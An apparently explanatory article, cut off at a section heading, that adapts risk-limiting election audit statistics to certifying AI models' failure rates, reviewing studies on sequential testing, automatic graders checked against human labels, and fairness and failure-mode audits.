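A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, but people often use it to judge performance on a wider task. Wang and colleagues treat the benchmark as a random sample from that task. Their method stops as soon as the results are enough to answer the user's question, such as whether the error rate exceeds a threshold. In tests with GPT-4o on three benchmarks, it needed 20% to 40% fewer benchmark questions than a full run for similar accuracy. If the benchmark runs out first, the method reports that it needs more data, because grading every question settles the model's score on the benchmark but leaves some uncertainty about its performance on the wider task.

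### Budgets and giving up

An audit of an open stream needs a sample budget, because it might otherwise never end if the model's failure rate is at or above the threshold. The budget doesn't weaken the guarantee, since cutting off the sample can only remove chances to certify, as *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes for a similar test. The evaluator can extend the budget after seeing the results, as long as the wealth carries over.

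A good model is less likely to pass if the budget of test cases is small. In the worked example, almost half of the models that fail 0.5% of the time would not pass with a budget of 1,600 cases, compared with only about 4% with a budget of 5,000. The developer and the evaluator should calculate these chances before they start, since no model could pass with those bets and a budget below 595 cases.

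The evaluator can save money by stopping early when a model looks unlikely to pass. One simple rule is to stop if the wealth falls to 1/20. If the model's true failure rate is 0.5% or lower, Ville's inequality applied to 1/T limits the chance of ever stopping this way to at most 5%, so the rule rejects few of the models the test was designed to pass. A model that fails 2% of the time would reach 1/20 after roughly 370 cases on average.

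An evaluator who stops testing without certifying a model has not shown that its failure rate is above the limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* uses a rule that stops when the data show that the rate is within the limit, or when they show that it is above it. This rule is better suited to a model with a failure rate of 0.8%, which an evaluator might fail to certify but should not report as above the limit.

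An evaluator who runs out of money before the model earns a certificate can still report a higher limit on its failure rate. Suppose the evaluator has tested 3,000 cases and seen 25 failures. The wealth for the 1% threshold is about 0.1, so the model gets no certificate. But if the evaluator repeats the calculation for higher thresholds, each time betting on half the threshold, the wealth is above 20 for a threshold of 1.4%. The evaluator can then report that the failure rate is below 1.4%. Trying several thresholds requires no correction, because the wealth is always larger for a higher threshold. The report can therefore be false only if the wealth calculated for the model's true failure rate has reached 20, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

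Retesting is more dangerous because, as Littlewood and Wright observe, any system will eventually pass if it can take the same test often enough, even if nobody fixes its faults. If each fresh audit has a 5% chance of passing a bad model, 14 attempts give it a better than even chance of a certificate. If the model hasn't changed, the evaluator should carry over the wealth from the previous audit instead of starting again at 1. Alternatively, the evaluator can set the risk limit at 2.5% for the first attempt and halve it for each later one, which keeps the total risk below 5% however many attempts there are.

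The next step is less clear when the developer has fixed something in between. In the reactor case, the regulator would not license software with a known fault, regardless of the statistics, so every failure led to a repair and a new test. Littlewood and Wright propose that the length of the new test should depend on the results of the old one. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, it must then complete 5,635 further demands without a failure, compared with 4,602 in the original test under their version of the calculation. If it fails on the last demand of the first test, it needs only 2,033 more.

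Their rule assumes that the repair introduces no new faults. That may be reasonable for a small change to a conventional program, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour on any input. The test of a retrained model should start again with a wealth of 1, and the evaluator should count the earlier attempts when setting the new test's risk limit.

### Several limits at once

A developer usually has to meet more than one limit. For a medical chatbot, the limits might be 5% for rude answers, 1% for wrong doses and 0.1% for revealing other people's records. The evaluator scores each output three times, once for each kind of failure, and keeps three wealths, each with its own p0 and q. If the certificate requires all three wealths to reach 20, each test can use the full 5% risk limit, for the same reason that an election audit can test every pairing of candidates without a correction.

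All three tests can share the same cases, so the total depends mainly on the strictest limit. The chatbot needs at least 2,995 cases to pass the records test, and by then a good model will probably have passed the other two. Setting a loose limit for all failures and a strict one for the worst is also a practical way to handle severity.

An overall limit can hide a serious problem in a small group of users. If Spanish speakers send 5% of the requests and the model fails them 10% of the time, they add only half a percentage point to the overall failure rate. Testing a separate limit for each group takes more cases, because each case belongs to only one group. To show that the failure rate for Spanish speakers is below 1%, the evaluator needs at least 299 of their cases. Finding that many would take about 6,000 draws from all requests, so sampling each group separately requires far fewer cases.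 Ten groups would still need at least 2,990 cases in total.

Requiring every test to succeed also makes it harder for a good model to pass. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten group tests within the budget, and the samples are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The developer can raise that chance with a bigger budget or with a model whose failure rates are further below the limits.

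The evaluator must correct for testing several groups if the certificate can list some limits as met and others as not. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly at the limit in each of ten groups. If each group has a separate sample and a 5% risk limit, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 40%. A 0.5% risk limit for each group keeps that chance to at most 5%. This raises the target wealth from 20 to 200, and a test that took 1,900 cases on average now takes about 3,400.

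## Can an automatic grader play the part of the voting machine?

In a comparison audit, officials check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of it. A language model could supply similar records for another model's outputs by cheaply grading all of them, and people could then check a random sample of the grades. The audit's guarantee holds even if the grader is poor, but a poor grader can make the audit require more human labels than it would without one. Such graders also make mistakes far more often than ballot scanners do.

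### What counts as evidence in a comparison audit

Many voting systems can export a cast-vote record for each ballot, listing the votes the machine read. Auditors score the record and their own hand reading of the ballot with the same assorter, which gives 1 to a vote for Alice, the reported winner, 0 to a vote for Bob, and 1/2 to anything else. The overstatement is the record's score minus the hand reading's score. It is positive if the machine's error helped Alice and negative if it hurt her.

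Let m be Alice's reported lead as a fraction of all ballots. The records then have an average score of 1/2 + m/2, so Alice really won if the average overstatement is below m/2. Stark turns this condition into a new assorter:

value = (1 − overstatement)/(2 − m)

The average of these values is above 1/2 exactly when Alice won. With a lead of 10 percentage points, they are:

| Machine's record | Hand reading | Overstatement | Value |
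|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | 0 | 0.526 |
| Bob | Bob | 0 | 0.526 |
| Alice | Blank | 1/2 | 0.263 |
| Alice | Bob | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | Alice | −1 | 1.053 |

The wealth and the stopping rule are the same as before. With the largest possible bet, each match multiplies the wealth by 0.526/0.5, or 1.053, and 59 matches in a row take it past 20. But a single ballot that the machine recorded for Alice and the auditors read as a vote for Bob would then reduce the wealth to zero. The lecture notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* use a rule that holds back a little of the wealth. Their formula gives a sample size of 61 ballots for a 10-point lead at a 5% risk limit, if there are no errors. BRAVO, which doesn't use the records, needs about 600.

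### Why the sample grows more slowly

*The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) explains that one error changes the lead by at most two votes, so if the machines named the wrong winner, at least m/2 of their records must be wrong.

To rule this out at a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit needs about 6/m matching ballots, while a polling audit needs about 6/m² ballots. Comparison therefore needs a tenth as many ballots as polling when the lead is 10 points, and a hundredth as many when the lead is one point (roughly 600 instead of 60,000).

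This advantage depends on errors being rare compared with the lead. Under the rule in the lecture notes, with a 10-point lead, a blank ballot that the machine recorded as a vote for Alice adds about 13 ballots to the sample, and a vote for Bob recorded as a vote for Alice adds about 67. With a one-point lead, the same errors add about 136 and 680 ballots. Fuller and colleagues calculate that, with typical rates of small errors, an audit of a one-point lead would have a 95% chance of finishing within 1,220 ballots, about twice the number needed with no errors. If the machines overstated the lead by one vote on more than about 0.7% of the ballots, the audit would probably end in a full hand count.

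Auditors also need a rule for ballots they can't find. Stark's software treats a missing ballot as a vote for the loser, so losing a ballot can never help the reported winner.

### Filling in missing records

Many American voting systems can link each postal ballot to its record, but not each ballot cast in person. To protect voters' privacy, they report the records of in-person ballots as a batch, without showing which record belongs to which ballot.

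Stark's ONEAudit method gives every ballot in such a batch the batch's average score as its record. Suppose a batch has 70 votes for Alice and 30 for Bob. Each ballot gets a record of 0.7, so a ballot for Alice has an overstatement of −0.3 and a ballot for Bob has one of 0.7. If the batch total is right, the overstatements cancel out over the batch. The method works best with lopsided batches. If every vote in a batch is for Alice, the average is exactly right for each ballot. But if every ballot is in a batch that splits 55–45, the method needs about 600 ballots, the same as polling.

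Auditors have to size their bets for this mixture of exact and averaged records. Spertus, Glazer and Stark (2025), in *Dice, but don’t slice*, simulated contests with 200,000 ballot cards, half of them with individual records and half in batches of 1,000. For a correctly reported 10-point lead with every batch split 55–45, the average samples at a 5% risk limit were:

| How the auditors bet | Cards checked |
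|---|---|
| Best fixed bet if the reported totals are right | 313 |
| Money spread evenly over 100 bet sizes | 373 |
| ALPHA's moving estimate, default settings | 1,139 |
| Bet designed for complete individual records | 110,469 |

ALPHA's usual estimate makes the bets too small because it treats the numbers as varying as much as votes in a poll. It needed nearly twice as many cards as BRAVO would, so it gained nothing from the individual records. The bet designed for complete records is too large. It stakes nearly everything and loses about half its wealth whenever a card from one of the batches is for Bob.

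Across all their simulations, Spertus and colleagues found that better bets cut the expected workload by 70% to 85% compared with the existing version of ONEAudit. The improvement was smaller in their test on San Francisco's 2024 mayoral race, where 87% of the 1.6 million cards had individual records. There, the sample size sufficient for 80% of audits fell from 192 cards to 111, assuming no counting errors. Sampling cards with and without individual records separately increased the workload by about 25% on average.

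ONEAudit shows that a ballot's record doesn't have to come from reading that ballot. Auditors can use any number they fix beforehand, and a more accurate one reduces the sample they need. An AI evaluator could therefore use a grader's estimated probability of failure as an output's record, or the average for similar outputs when the grader gives no estimate.

### From ballots to graded outputs

Suppose a model has produced a log of outputs, an automatic grader has marked each one as a pass or a failure, and people then check a random sample. A missed failure is an overstatement, because it makes the model look better than it is. A false alarm is an understatement. As shares of all the outputs,

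true failure rate = grader's failure rate + missed failures − false alarms

The model's failure rate is below the threshold p0 if the grader's missed failures exceed its false alarms, as shares of all graded items, by less than the gap between p0 and the failure rate the grader reports. That gap corresponds to the reported lead in an election. The evaluator can test the claim with the same kind of bet, on the difference between each grade and its human label.

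A perfect grader would save the most work on models whose failure rates are close to the limit. If the limit is 1% and a model fails 0.5% of the time, people would need to check 598 outputs with the grader, compared with about 1,940 on average without it. For a model that fails 0.8% of the time, they would need to check 1,497 with the grader and 13,800 without it. The grader saves nothing for a model that never fails, because 299 human labels with no failures are enough without it.

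Real graders make mistakes, and the number of human labels then depends on how common those mistakes are compared with the failures. The table shows roughly how many labels an evaluator would need on average at a 5% risk limit, with the ideal bet in each case:

| Grader | 10% threshold, model fails 5% | 1% threshold, model fails 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No grader | 180 | 1,940 |
| Perfect | 59 | 598 |
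| Misses 20% of failures, flags 2% of good outputs | 105 | 4,300 |
| Misses 60% of failures, flags 5% of good outputs | 200 | 11,500 |

The chance of a false pass is at most 5% in every row, so even the worst grader here wastes people's time but doesn't make the certificate less safe. The better of the two imperfect graders cuts the number of labels needed by over 40% at the 10% threshold but more than doubles it at the 1% threshold, where its false alarms outnumber the model's real failures by four to one.

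The grader's error rate is the biggest practical difference from elections. A scanner might misread one ballot in a thousand in a contest with a lead of several percentage points. A grader that is wrong 2% of the time has an error rate twice the failure rate that a 1% threshold allows.

### Choosing which outputs people check

The evaluator could use the grader less crudely by having people check flagged outputs much more often than the rest, since all of those false alarms are among the 2.4% of outputs that the grader flagged. The evaluator could also give the grades less weight if they turn out to be unreliable.

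Accountants face a similar choice when they have too many transactions to examine. In 2023, Shekhar and co-authors brought risk-limiting audits to finance, using a model's predictions to guide which transactions auditors sampled.

Uneven sampling requires a correction, because the outputs that people check are no longer typical. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, start with a prediction of the human label for each item, based on the graders' outputs. If a person checks the item, they add the prediction's error, divided by the probability that the item would be checked. In its simplest form, the score is

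score = prediction + (human label − prediction)/probability of a check

Items that nobody checks keep the prediction as their score. Suppose the prediction is 0.9, the true label is 0 and the chance of a check is 20%. The score is 0.9 − 0.9/0.2 = −3.6 with a check and 0.9 without one. The expected score is 0.2 × (−3.6) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0, the true label. This holds however bad the prediction is, so the guarantee depends on the random checks and not on the grader. A bad prediction only makes the scores vary more.

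Every item must have some chance of being checked by a person. That chance can depend on the grades and on earlier human labels, but not on the item's own human label, which nobody has seen yet. Within those limits, the method sends people the items whose human labels are hardest to predict, judging by the labels so far. In simulations, this rule needed about 10% fewer labels than checking at random. Choosing items on which the graders disagreed did markedly worse than choosing at random, because three graders can agree and still be wrong.

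Gao and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They estimated how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same choice as the person, which was about 62% of the time. Three cheaper models acted as graders. The method keeps a running range for the agreement rate that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every look. Narrowing this range to 10 percentage points took about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. On political news articles the figures were 483 and 566, and on headlines that might contain misinformation they were 616 and 742.

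The guarantee also held in simulations where the graders were all biased in the same direction or all wrong about the same 8% of items.

These results don't show how many human labels the graders saved, because the rival methods used graders too. With no grader, about 360 randomly chosen human labels would give an ordinary 95% range of the same width on Chatbot Arena, if the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance and checked the result only once. Many of the 870 labels are therefore probably needed only because the evaluator can stop at any time.

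The method estimates a rate, but an evaluator could also use it to certify a model by collecting labels until the whole range for its failure rate is below p0. A range 10 points wide can't fit below a 1% threshold, so certifying a model at that threshold would take many more labels than the experiments used.

### Measuring the grader's error rates instead

Another approach is to estimate how often the grader errs and then correct its overall failure rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small set of outputs to find the share of failures that the grader catches and the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. They then convert the threshold into the grader's terms:

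converted threshold = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × p0

If the grader catches 80% of failures and flags 2% of good outputs, it would flag 9.8% of all outputs when the true failure rate is 10%. The model passes if the share the grader flags in a much larger set is far enough below 9.8% to allow for the uncertainty in all these estimates.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test kept false passes to about 5%. Its mathematical guarantee is weaker than an election audit's. The theorem caps the risk at 5% plus error terms that vanish only as the sets of labels grow, although Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding for finite samples. The test also fixes its sample sizes in advance, so an evaluator can't keep checking the results and stop when they are good.

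This method makes poor use of human labels when failures are rare. Suppose people label 1,000 outputs, ten of them failures, and the grader marks another 10,000. Suppose also that the grader is again estimated to catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of good outputs. At a failure threshold of 1%, the grader would then flag 2.78% of outputs, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers the pass mark to about 1.98%. The grader would still flag about 2% of outputs from a model that never fails, so that model would be slightly more likely to miss the pass mark than to meet it. The same model would be certain to pass after 299 human labels with no grader.

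By Feng and colleagues' rule, this grader would not be worth using for a model that fails 5% of the time, even at a 10% threshold. But in the same case, checking individual grades against human labels, as a comparison audit does, reduced the number of labels from 180 to 105.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated how often graders corrected in this way save any human labels. They had eight models grade one another's answers to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairings of grader and graded model. The benchmark has an answer key, so they could measure every grader's errors and calculate how many human labels an evaluator would have needed. The grader saved labels in only 6 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, no grader saved any. These calculations favour the graders, since they assume unlimited automatic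 grades and ignore the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the error rates.

Automatic grading helped most when GPT-5.5 graded the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, cutting the number of human labels needed by about 31%. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but an evaluator would have needed four times as many human labels as with no grader. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that approved every answer would also be right about 81% of the time.

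Grading also costs money. In the six pairs where the grader saved labels, it saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

That fourfold increase comes largely from the method of correction. If 84% of the verdicts are right, the difference between verdict and truth is zero for 84% of the answers. Averaging those differences would take about as many human labels as ignoring the grader would to reach the same precision. Election auditors compare individual ballots with their records and never estimate a scanner's error rates to correct the count. AI evaluators should probably compare individual grades with human labels in the same way.

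Choi and colleagues also tried using only the confidence a model reports in its own answers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and had simulated reviewers check a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The models' confidence was badly calibrated, but grouping by it still helped because answers with higher confidence were more often correct.

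### When people disagree about the label

States have rules for interpreting unclear marks on ballots, and such marks are rare. Fuller and colleagues cite estimates that the machine's record and the hand reading disagree on up to 0.5% of ballots. They propose letting the machine list several possible readings of an unclear mark, each with a probability, so that a disagreement over the mark weakens the evidence less. This reduces the audit's sample by more than 10% when the winner leads by one percentage point.

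People disagree much more about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful or a summary is misleading than about how to read a ballot. Gao and colleagues assume that human labels contain no errors, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement over safety judgements would require a different model of the truth. The random checks protect the evaluator from a bad grader, but not from bad human labels. If reviewers overlook a third of the failures, a model certified as failing less than 1% of the time could fail almost 1.5% of the time, and more labels from the same reviewers would not reveal it.

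An evaluator could treat a disputed output as election auditors treat a missing ballot, and count it as a failure. That keeps the certificate safe as long as at least one reviewer notices each failure. But if reviewers disagree about 2% of a model's outputs, the model can't meet a 1% failure limit under that rule, however good it is.

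## What have sequential audits of AI systems found so far?

Researchers have tried sequential audits on hiring tools, income predictions, medical images and language models. The audits can expose a large failure within a few dozen or a few hundred cases, but they often need thousands when a system is close to the allowed limit. Few start from the assumption, as an election audit does, that the system is faulty until the data show otherwise.

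### A hiring audit on the election model

*Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis about software that screens job applicants, follows the election design most closely. It tests whether the software meets the four-fifths rule, which says that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Software that selects 50% of men would pass if it selected 45% of women, a ratio of 0.9, but fail if it selected 35%, a ratio of 0.7.

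Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices while missing some harmful ones. For example, software that selects 99% of men and 80% of women passes because the ratio of the selection rates is 0.81, although it rejects women 20 times as often as men.

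The thesis used employment data collected for New York City's Local Law 144. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an outside audit for race and gender bias, publish the report and tell applicants about the tool.

As in an RLA, the burden of proof is on the system. The audit stops early only if the sample shows that the software is fair. Otherwise, the auditors keep asking for more data. The audit caught every violation, and the version for several groups confirmed fairness after sampling 66% of the data on average.

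The perfect detection rate is unsurprising because an audit of unfair software will usually continue until the auditors have seen all the data, which gives them the exact selection rates. They can miss a violation only if a misleading sample ends the audit early, and the risk limit caps the chance of that.

The saving of a third is small compared with that in election audits, which can confirm a statewide winner from a few hundred ballots. The most likely reason is that the datasets are much smaller. To confirm the 50–45 example, auditors have to show that the selection rate for women is above 40%, which is 80% of the rate for men. With a 5% risk limit and plenty of data, that takes roughly 1,000 people from each group. If the data cover only 500 people in each group, auditors who sample without replacement would have to check well over half of them. Adding groups makes this worse, because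 the slowest comparison will often involve a small group or a ratio close to 0.8.

A sequential audit also can't correct flaws in the data it draws from. *Auditing the Audits* found that the bias audits published under Local Law 144 have missing demographic data, unclear aggregation and questionable use of test data.

### An audit that goes looking for failures

Developers often test a system by looking for its weak spots, choosing each case based on earlier results and stopping after perhaps 10 to 50 cases. This sample can't measure the average failure rate, because the developers picked the cases that looked most likely to fail. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a sample can show instead.

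They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that is large enough to matter and on which the system's average score is below a target. In their experiments, the group has to contain at least 5% of all inputs. The audit then tests two null hypotheses at once:

- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. If the data overturn it, the system fails the audit.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases, and will keep choosing failing groups from then on. If the data overturn it, the system passes.

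The model's null hypothesis is that the system is sound. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor will find a fault, which is closer to the null hypothesis in a risk-limiting audit, but it applies to one particular search and not to the whole system.

Each null hypothesis has its own wealth. In the simplest version, the multipliers have the same form as in the failure-rate test. If the target accuracy is g and the bet is on accuracy a, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by a/g and a wrong one by (1 − a)/(1 − g).

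The auditor tries to reject the model's null by betting on an accuracy below the target. With a target of 85% and a bet on 60%, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 2.67 and each correct one by 0.71. If the system's accuracy in the tested group is 60%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 16 cases on average. The auditor can switch to another group at any time, because the model's null is that *every* large group meets the target, and if that is true, no choice of groups gives the auditor an advantage.

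The bet must be on an accuracy above the target to reject the auditor's null hypothesis. If the bet is on 95%, each correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.12 and each wrong answer divides it by three, so a system passes if its first 27 answers are correct.

The second wealth starts to change only at case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test can pass a system more often than its error limit allows. Suppose one auditor will find a failure mode at case m and another never will. Their results before case m may be identical, so a test that often passed the second auditor's system early would pass the first auditor's system just as often.

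A fixed bet works badly if the auditor doesn't know where the failures are, so a second version updates the bet from earlier answers, much as ALPHA does. A third version also divides the starting money among bets that begin at different cases, so that an unproductive early search doesn't use it all up. Both changes preserve the guarantee.

### When a pass means the system is sound

A system can pass this audit and still have a failure mode. Suppose a system gets every chemistry question wrong, and an auditor asks it only about biology. The auditor's null hypothesis is false because this search will never find the failure, so the system can pass without any statistical error. The 5% limit does not cover that mistake. An election audit avoids it by drawing ballots at random, so nobody has to trust the auditors to choose the right ballots to check.

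Zhou and colleagues call a search asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the search eventually settles on groups that score below the target. They prove that with such a search, as the budget m grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the system has no failure mode. One way to make a search asymptotically consistent is to keep drawing some cases at random while learning to predict which inputs the system gets wrong.

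The theorem doesn't specify how large the budget has to be, and the experiments mostly used 40 cases. If a failure mode covers 5% of inputs, 40 random cases will contain about two examples of it on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Before anyone relies on a pass, the auditor should probably have to show that the search finds failures in systems known to have them.

The test's conclusion is also fairly weak. To keep the mathematics manageable, its null hypothesis is that *every* group chosen from case m onwards scores below the target. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one of those groups met the target.

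### What the experiments found

The first experiment simulated a model's answers to 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The researchers set the probability of a correct answer for each type of question. For biology and physics, it was at least 85%. For chemistry, it was between 25% and 40% in the worst version of the simulated model and between 92% and 96% in the sound version. The target was 85%, the error limit was 5%, and each audit could use up to 250 questions.

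The automated auditor wasn't given the subject of any question. After each answer, it retrained a small set of neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the model would answer correctly, and it usually drew the next question from the 5% that the model was predicted to be most likely to get wrong. Across 100 simulated audits of each version, this approach detected the failures much more often than methods that fixed their sampling plan in advance. It worked best with bets that were adjusted based on the answers and allowed for a late start.

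The fixed plans often passed models that had a failure mode. These passes were correct under the definition, because the plans' searches would not have settled on the failing group, but the certificate would badly mislead a customer who saw it. Every method passed sound models at a high rate, though better auditors took longer because they kept finding the groups with the lowest scores.

Chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, so the weakness was not well hidden. A failure confined to 5% of inputs would be a harder and more useful test.

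The second experiment used a real system, a language model that extracts details such as housing problems and drug use from hospital notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 answers to compare. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category. Agreement was below the target of 83% in 11 categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the method that had worked best in the simulation again detected the problem most often.

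An audit of the system's overall rate of disagreement with the experts would have reached the opposite verdict. Confirming that this rate is below 17% would take about 310 randomly drawn answers on average. Both verdicts would be right, because a system can meet an overall limit and still fail badly in two-fifths of its categories.

### Why about 20 cases can be enough

Zhou and colleagues report that some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. In the simulation, the audits that took 15 to 25 cases all found that the model failed, and the auditor already knew where the failures were. Passing takes longer. With a budget of 40 and a target of 85%, a model needs 19 correct answers in a row from case 40 onwards even under the boldest bet, so it can't pass before case 58.

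These numbers are compatible with the 299 clean cases needed to certify a failure rate below 1%. The simulation allowed a failure rate of 15%, and at that limit even an ordinary audit of the average needs only 19 clean cases. The failing group was also far above the limit. If the limit were 1% and a known group failed 2% of the time, showing that the group was over the limit would take about 770 cases on average. The samples were therefore small because the limit was loose and a known group had a high failure rate. A developer who needs to certify a low failure rate can't expect to need so few cases.

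### Audits that presume the system is fair

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) considers an outside auditor who can only query a system and see its decisions. The null hypothesis is that the gap between two groups is within a tolerance, so the auditor starts by presuming that the system is compliant.

The test reports a violation when the data are about 16 times as likely under the best-fitting gap above the tolerance as under the best-fitting gap within it. To declare the system compliant, the ratio it requires in the other direction is less than five to one. An RLA would require stronger evidence for compliance than for a violation. The cut-offs come from a simpler kind of test, and the researchers don't claim that they guarantee any particular error rate.

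They tested models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using two sets of census-type data, with a tolerance of five percentage points between men and women. One measure compared how often the model predicted a high income for each sex. The other made the same comparison only among people who really had a high income. Each audit had a budget of 4,000 queries, and the researchers ran it 20 times. These are some of the results:

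| Data and people compared | True gap | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| California, everyone | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| Adult, high earners | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| California, high earners | 2.0 points | 70% | 0% | 30% | 2,711 |
| California, high earners | 0.9 points | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1,257 |

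As with close elections, audits take far more work when the true gap is near the tolerance. In the last row, two of the 20 audits reached the wrong verdict, which is too few to show that the true error rate is above 5%.

The 80% of audits that ended without a verdict had no full count to fall back on. The Adult audit pool contains only 3,362 high earners, fewer than the budget, so an audit could check every record and still be inconclusive. The test treats the records as a sample from a larger population even after all of them have been checked. An RLA would have calculated the gap from the full set of records.

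Access to the model's raw internal scores reduced the average for the second row from 2,349 queries to 708. But the audit that used those scores measured a gap in the scores rather than in the decisions, and the extra access often didn't help for high earners.

### Watching many groups at once

In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) studied a system that serves many groups, such as a medical model that reads several types of scan. Their null hypothesis is that the system works as intended for *every* group. The audit again starts from the presumption that the system is sound and aims to raise an alarm quickly if it isn't.

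Each group has its own wealth, and these can be combined by multiplying or averaging them. Suppose there are ten groups and the alarm sounds at 100, for an error limit of 1%. If every group has a wealth of 2, the product is 1,024, as with the ten counties, but the average is 2. If one group has reached 2,000 and the other nine have fallen to 0.5 each, the average is about 200, but the product is about 4. The product is therefore better when many groups have problems, and the average is better when only one does.

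Since nobody knows beforehand which situation applies, Bharti and colleagues put half the starting money on each method. The combined wealth is 513 in the first example and 102 in the second, so the alarm sounds in both. They prove that this mixture is nearly as fast as the better method in either situation.

In simulations with 250 groups, the product detected a problem within about 50 rounds when three-quarters of the groups had one. When only a few groups had a problem, it had still detected nothing after 1,000 rounds. Each round takes one case from every group, so even 50 rounds use 12,500 cases.

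They also tested ConceptCLIP, a model that interprets medical images, on ten combinations of scan type and body part. Its predictions were off by at least five percentage points on average for eight of the ten, and the product and the mixture detected these errors fastest. When the researchers corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy images, the average detected the remaining error faster than either, though the mixture was nearly as fast.

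This test can detect bias, but it cannot certify a model as unbiased. The null hypothesis is zero bias, so the test will eventually detect even a trivial bias. If it has not detected any, the auditor may not have enough data yet. The test also measures average bias, which can be zero for a model that is often wrong in both directions.

### Estimating a score instead of reaching a verdict

Other recent methods estimate a model's score and stop when the estimate is precise enough, without first assuming that the model is faulty or sound. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ask which questions from a fixed benchmark an evaluator should use first. The evaluator can use older models' results on the same questions to help predict which ones the new model will get right, and then favour the questions that seem most informative.

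One study tested sequential auditing on simulated models with 500 questions, stopping each audit when the estimated range for the model's accuracy had narrowed to a chosen width between 5 and 15 percentage points. No way of choosing questions was best for all five kinds of simulated model. Picking questions uniformly at random, as in an election audit, often did about as well as more complex rules and sometimes better.

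This is partly because selective questioning samples questions unevenly, and the correction for that gives extra weight to answers to questions that were unlikely to be chosen. A single such answer can change the estimate a lot, so the evaluator has to bet cautiously on every question. The predictions can also be poor when the new model differs from the older ones. The software used in the experiments checked only a grid of possible accuracies, and the researchers say this shortcut doesn't strictly preserve the guarantee.

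*CELEUS* (2026) reports better results from a similar approach, which needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than rival methods to reach the same precision. It also points out that the stated confidence of Cer-Eval, the earlier method that stops a benchmark early, can be too high because Cer-Eval uses the same answers to group the questions and to calculate the range.

*CELEUS* also gives a formula for the uncertainty about the wider task that remains after the evaluator has graded every benchmark question. With half of a 5% error limit reserved for this step, a pool of 10,000 questions leaves an uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points in each direction. That is too much to certify a failure rate below 1%, although a formula designed for rare failures would leave much less uncertainty.

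*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief about the model's score and updates it with each answer. It argues that the conclusions are valid no matter why the evaluator stopped. They do follow correctly from the prior and the data, but unlike a risk limit, this kind of validity doesn't cap how often a bad model will pass.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) caps an error rate at every look, but it certifies only that one model beats another by a chosen margin, so the better model can still fail too often to be safe.

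### Has anyone used such a test to pass or fail a model?

These studies are research experiments, many with simulated models or old datasets, and none describes a laboratory, government institute or standards body that has used a sequential test to pass or fail a model. One of the researchers on the multi-group test works at Amazon, but according to the paper, the work is unrelated to that job. The lack of examples in these studies is only weak evidence that nobody uses sequential tests this way, since a company could run them privately or describe them in its own safety documents.

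New York City's Local Law 144 made audits compulsory, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published one. The law required employers to publish the results but not to stop using a biased tool, so even a perfect statistical test would not have kept one out of use.

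## What must hold before the guarantee means anything?

An election audit's risk limit depends on a complete and trustworthy set of paper ballots. If someone has added, removed or altered ballots, the audit can confirm only what the paper now shows. A full hand count doesn't fix this, because it uses the same ballots. Tests of AI models depend on similar conditions, but they also require the model to behave in the test as it does in use, a condition every ballot meets automatically.

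### Checking the paper before the count

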